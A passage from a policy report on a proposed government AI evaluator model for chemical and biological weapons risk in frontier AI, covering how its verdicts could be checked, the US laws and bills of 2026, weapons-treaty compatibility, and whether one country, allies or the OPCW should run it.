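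Officials could also give the developer a harmless version of the test. If the evaluator judged a model hazardous because of how it troubleshot work with a dangerous pathogen, officials could run the same kind of case with yeast and release the whole transcript. The developer could then dispute the grading publicly. This would expose a grader that was too generous or had misunderstood the task, but not a mistake about the pathogen itself.

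Published error rates would let outsiders judge the evaluator without seeing any one case. They would take years to mean much, because few models receive bad verdicts. If reviewers checked 20 bad verdicts and found no mistakes, the true share of mistaken ones could still be as high as:

1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%

At the rate in the example, with 40 models a year, collecting 20 bad verdicts would take nearly four years. In the meantime, the government could publish how the evaluator performed on ordinary biology, where outside experts can mark the same answers.

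Someone also has to review the system as a whole. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI+ to report to Congress every year. It also wants the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to assess CAISI+ after three years, and the National Academies to examine its scientific quality. To review an evaluator model, these bodies would need access to the classified marks as well as the public summary. The law should require their reports, because the administration was able to stop CAISI from publishing its model assessments in June 2026.

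All of these reviews depend on a record of how officials reached each verdict. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an expert group's report for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), contains useful rules for such a record. For the OPCW's own AI systems, the group wants qualified staff to make the final decisions and logs to show whether an error came from the software or a person. If a government applied these rules to an evaluator, a named official would sign every verdict and couldn't blame the model for it.

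### What the law required in December 2026

As of December 2026, no federal law required developers to submit their models to a government evaluator or obey its verdict. The June executive order expressly ruled out using its voluntary reviews as compulsory licences or permits. An evaluator could operate now, but developers could refuse to take part.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 relies on the companies themselves. President Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company agreed to four layers of controls:

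- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for biosecurity and chemical threats
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

An expert evaluator model fits this scheme awkwardly. Its main job, finding out what a model can do, belongs to the first layer, which the company runs itself. The outside auditor in the third layer assesses whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended" (The Tribune, *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*). An auditor could use a government evaluator to check a company's own test results, but the accord doesn't require this. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord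 doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a single testing method. The signatories did accept that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

California, New York and Illinois have passed their own safety laws for advanced models. New York's takes effect in January 2027. As passed in 2025, California's law requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and how far they involve outside evaluators, but it doesn't require an outside audit. Even a strict state audit law would be a weak basis for this proposal, because states can't give their auditors access to federal secrets.

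Congress may replace these state safety laws. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would require independent organisations to review the developers of the most advanced models. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, whose wider package would move the state laws to the federal level. The main federal proposals differ over who would do the testing and what would happen afterwards.

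| Proposal | Who would test or audit | What would follow |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Energy Department, partly in classified tests | No release without taking part; daily fines |
| American AI Security Act | NSA | Release generally depends on following its recommendations |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Licensed private auditors, overseen by CAISI | Fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the rules, but developers needn't follow auditors' advice |
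| AI Security and Innovation Act | CAISI | No new power over developers |

The first of these, from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is the closest to a legal basis for a compulsory evaluator. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers would have to supply their code, training data and weights on request. But the bill covers only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations. Epoch AI's speculative estimate puts even GPT-5 below that threshold. Most biological AI models are far smaller, so the bill would not cover them either. A threshold based on what a model can do would suit the proposal better, although somebody would have to test the model to know whether the rule applied.

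Bills that Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won majorities in both houses in November. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds bipartisan support for mandatory rules on advanced models, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. The president's new Super Intelligence Force, an interagency group, is due to report on AI's risks around the beginning of February.

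### Whether the weapons treaties allow it

The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing or keeping agents and toxins "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Countries that join the Chemical Weapons Convention promise never "to develop, produce, otherwise acquire, stockpile or retain chemical weapons". Under both treaties, whether a chemical or organism is allowed depends largely on its purpose, so a defence laboratory may keep a small amount of nerve agent to test gas masks.

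A defensive evaluator is probably lawful under these rules. It is software, so it is neither an agent nor a munition, and its purpose is to stop others from getting help with weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention also requires each member to take "any necessary measures to prohibit and prevent" biological weapons development on its territory. A government could argue that testing commercial AI models is one of those measures.

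Other countries might still suspect that the evaluator is weapons research, a risk the 2024 memorandum raised about classified tests. Only the owner's intentions would distinguish it from a tool for designing weapons, and outsiders can't inspect those. The Soviet Union secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme even after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, so other countries have little reason to trust a promise that a classified project is defensive.

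The United States has faced this suspicion. In 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without germs in it, to learn how it worked. American officials called the project defensive, but some experts thought it broke the treaty. An evaluator is easier to justify because it isn't a copy of a weapon. Still, the episode shows that countries can disagree about a secret project even when it really is defensive.

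Suspicion is harder to settle in biology than in chemistry because the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. Its members are supposed to exchange information each year on their biological defence programmes, and the Chemical Weapons Convention requires annual information on protective programmes. A government could declare the evaluator under both treaties, describing its purpose, host and jobs without revealing its test questions. It could also avoid giving the evaluator the jobs that look most like weapons design, because a model that grades answers against a marking scheme would be much easier to explain than one that solves the problems itself.

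The OPCW's experts recommend that the organisation explore AI tools for mapping the chemicals closely related to known chemical weapons and finding gaps in the present controls. This suggests they consider some defensive modelling of this kind compatible with the treaty when it serves preparedness. But the OPCW would do the work on behalf of all its members and with their knowledge, an advantage that a secret national project wouldn't have.

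### One country, a few allies or an international body

A single country could build an evaluator fastest and wouldn't have to share its secrets, but its verdicts would be the least convincing abroad. If an American evaluator cleared American models and condemned a Chinese one, officials in Beijing would probably see this as trade policy, and other governments couldn't check whether those officials were right.

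Allies could make the verdicts more credible without sharing model weights. For example, the United States and the United Kingdom could each train an evaluator on its own files, test the same candidate models, and exchange verdicts. Each would then have the second opinion that a ban requires. Because the two countries share intelligence, their evaluators would still make some of the same errors, but using different base models and having separate teams write the marking schemes would reduce the overlap.

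The US and UK governments already have an agreement to share research and model testing, and Rosen and Covino recommend more joint evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute might be the stronger partner. It has a larger budget than CAISI and, according to Transformer, more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI's findings may have stayed private, so this is weak evidence about the quality of its work.

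American proposals for wider cooperation are mostly limited to allies. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the draft calls for coalitions on AI standards with "like-minded governments" and expressly excludes China. A Senate bill from February 2026 would admit China only if it met certain trade conditions, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*. A coalition without China could share sensitive tests more easily than a worldwide body, but Chinese developers, who make many of the strongest public-weight models, would have no part in setting the standards.

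The OPCW would be the most natural international host for the chemical half of the work. Its membership includes the United States, China and Russia. The 15 experts behind its AI report represented 14 countries. The United States and the European Union helped pay for their work, and China hosted one of the meetings.

Their report recommends a chatbot for the OPCW's own staff, using a custom AI model on a secure computer with no outside connection. That setup sounds similar to an expert evaluator model, but the chatbot would translate and summarise documents, draft reports and give inspectors quick access to technical information about equipment and chemical processes. The experts took as a precedent a similar chatbot that the International Atomic Energy Agency already runs on its own premises. They also want the OPCW to evaluate or develop specialised models that identify chemicals from laboratory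 measurements and sensors.

The report's experts suggest that companies selling AI tools for planning chemical synthesis might test them for hazardous capabilities before release. The OPCW would keep a list of these companies, warn them about misuse and encourage them to adopt safeguards. It would also build its own ability to assess automated laboratories, mainly by monitoring the technology, talking to developers and running exercises. None of the report's 16 recommendations is for the OPCW to test other organisations' AI models for hazardous capabilities.

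Secrecy would make a larger role for the OPCW difficult, because governments are unlikely to give their most sensitive knowledge to an organisation whose members include their rivals. The experts note that little public information exists even on the nerve agents that the OPCW added to its list of most strictly controlled chemicals in 2020. Biology has no comparable organisation, only a small support unit in Geneva with no power to carry out inspections.

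An international body could still check national evaluators without holding one itself. The OPCW does something similar with chemical laboratories, which must correctly identify the contents of test samples before it will rely on their analyses. It could send every national evaluator the same set of harmless chemistry transcripts, already marked by an international panel, and publish how closely each evaluator's marks matched the panel's. The results would give developers and other governments an error rate measured by someone other than the evaluator's owner, though they wouldn't show how the evaluator performed on classified hazards.
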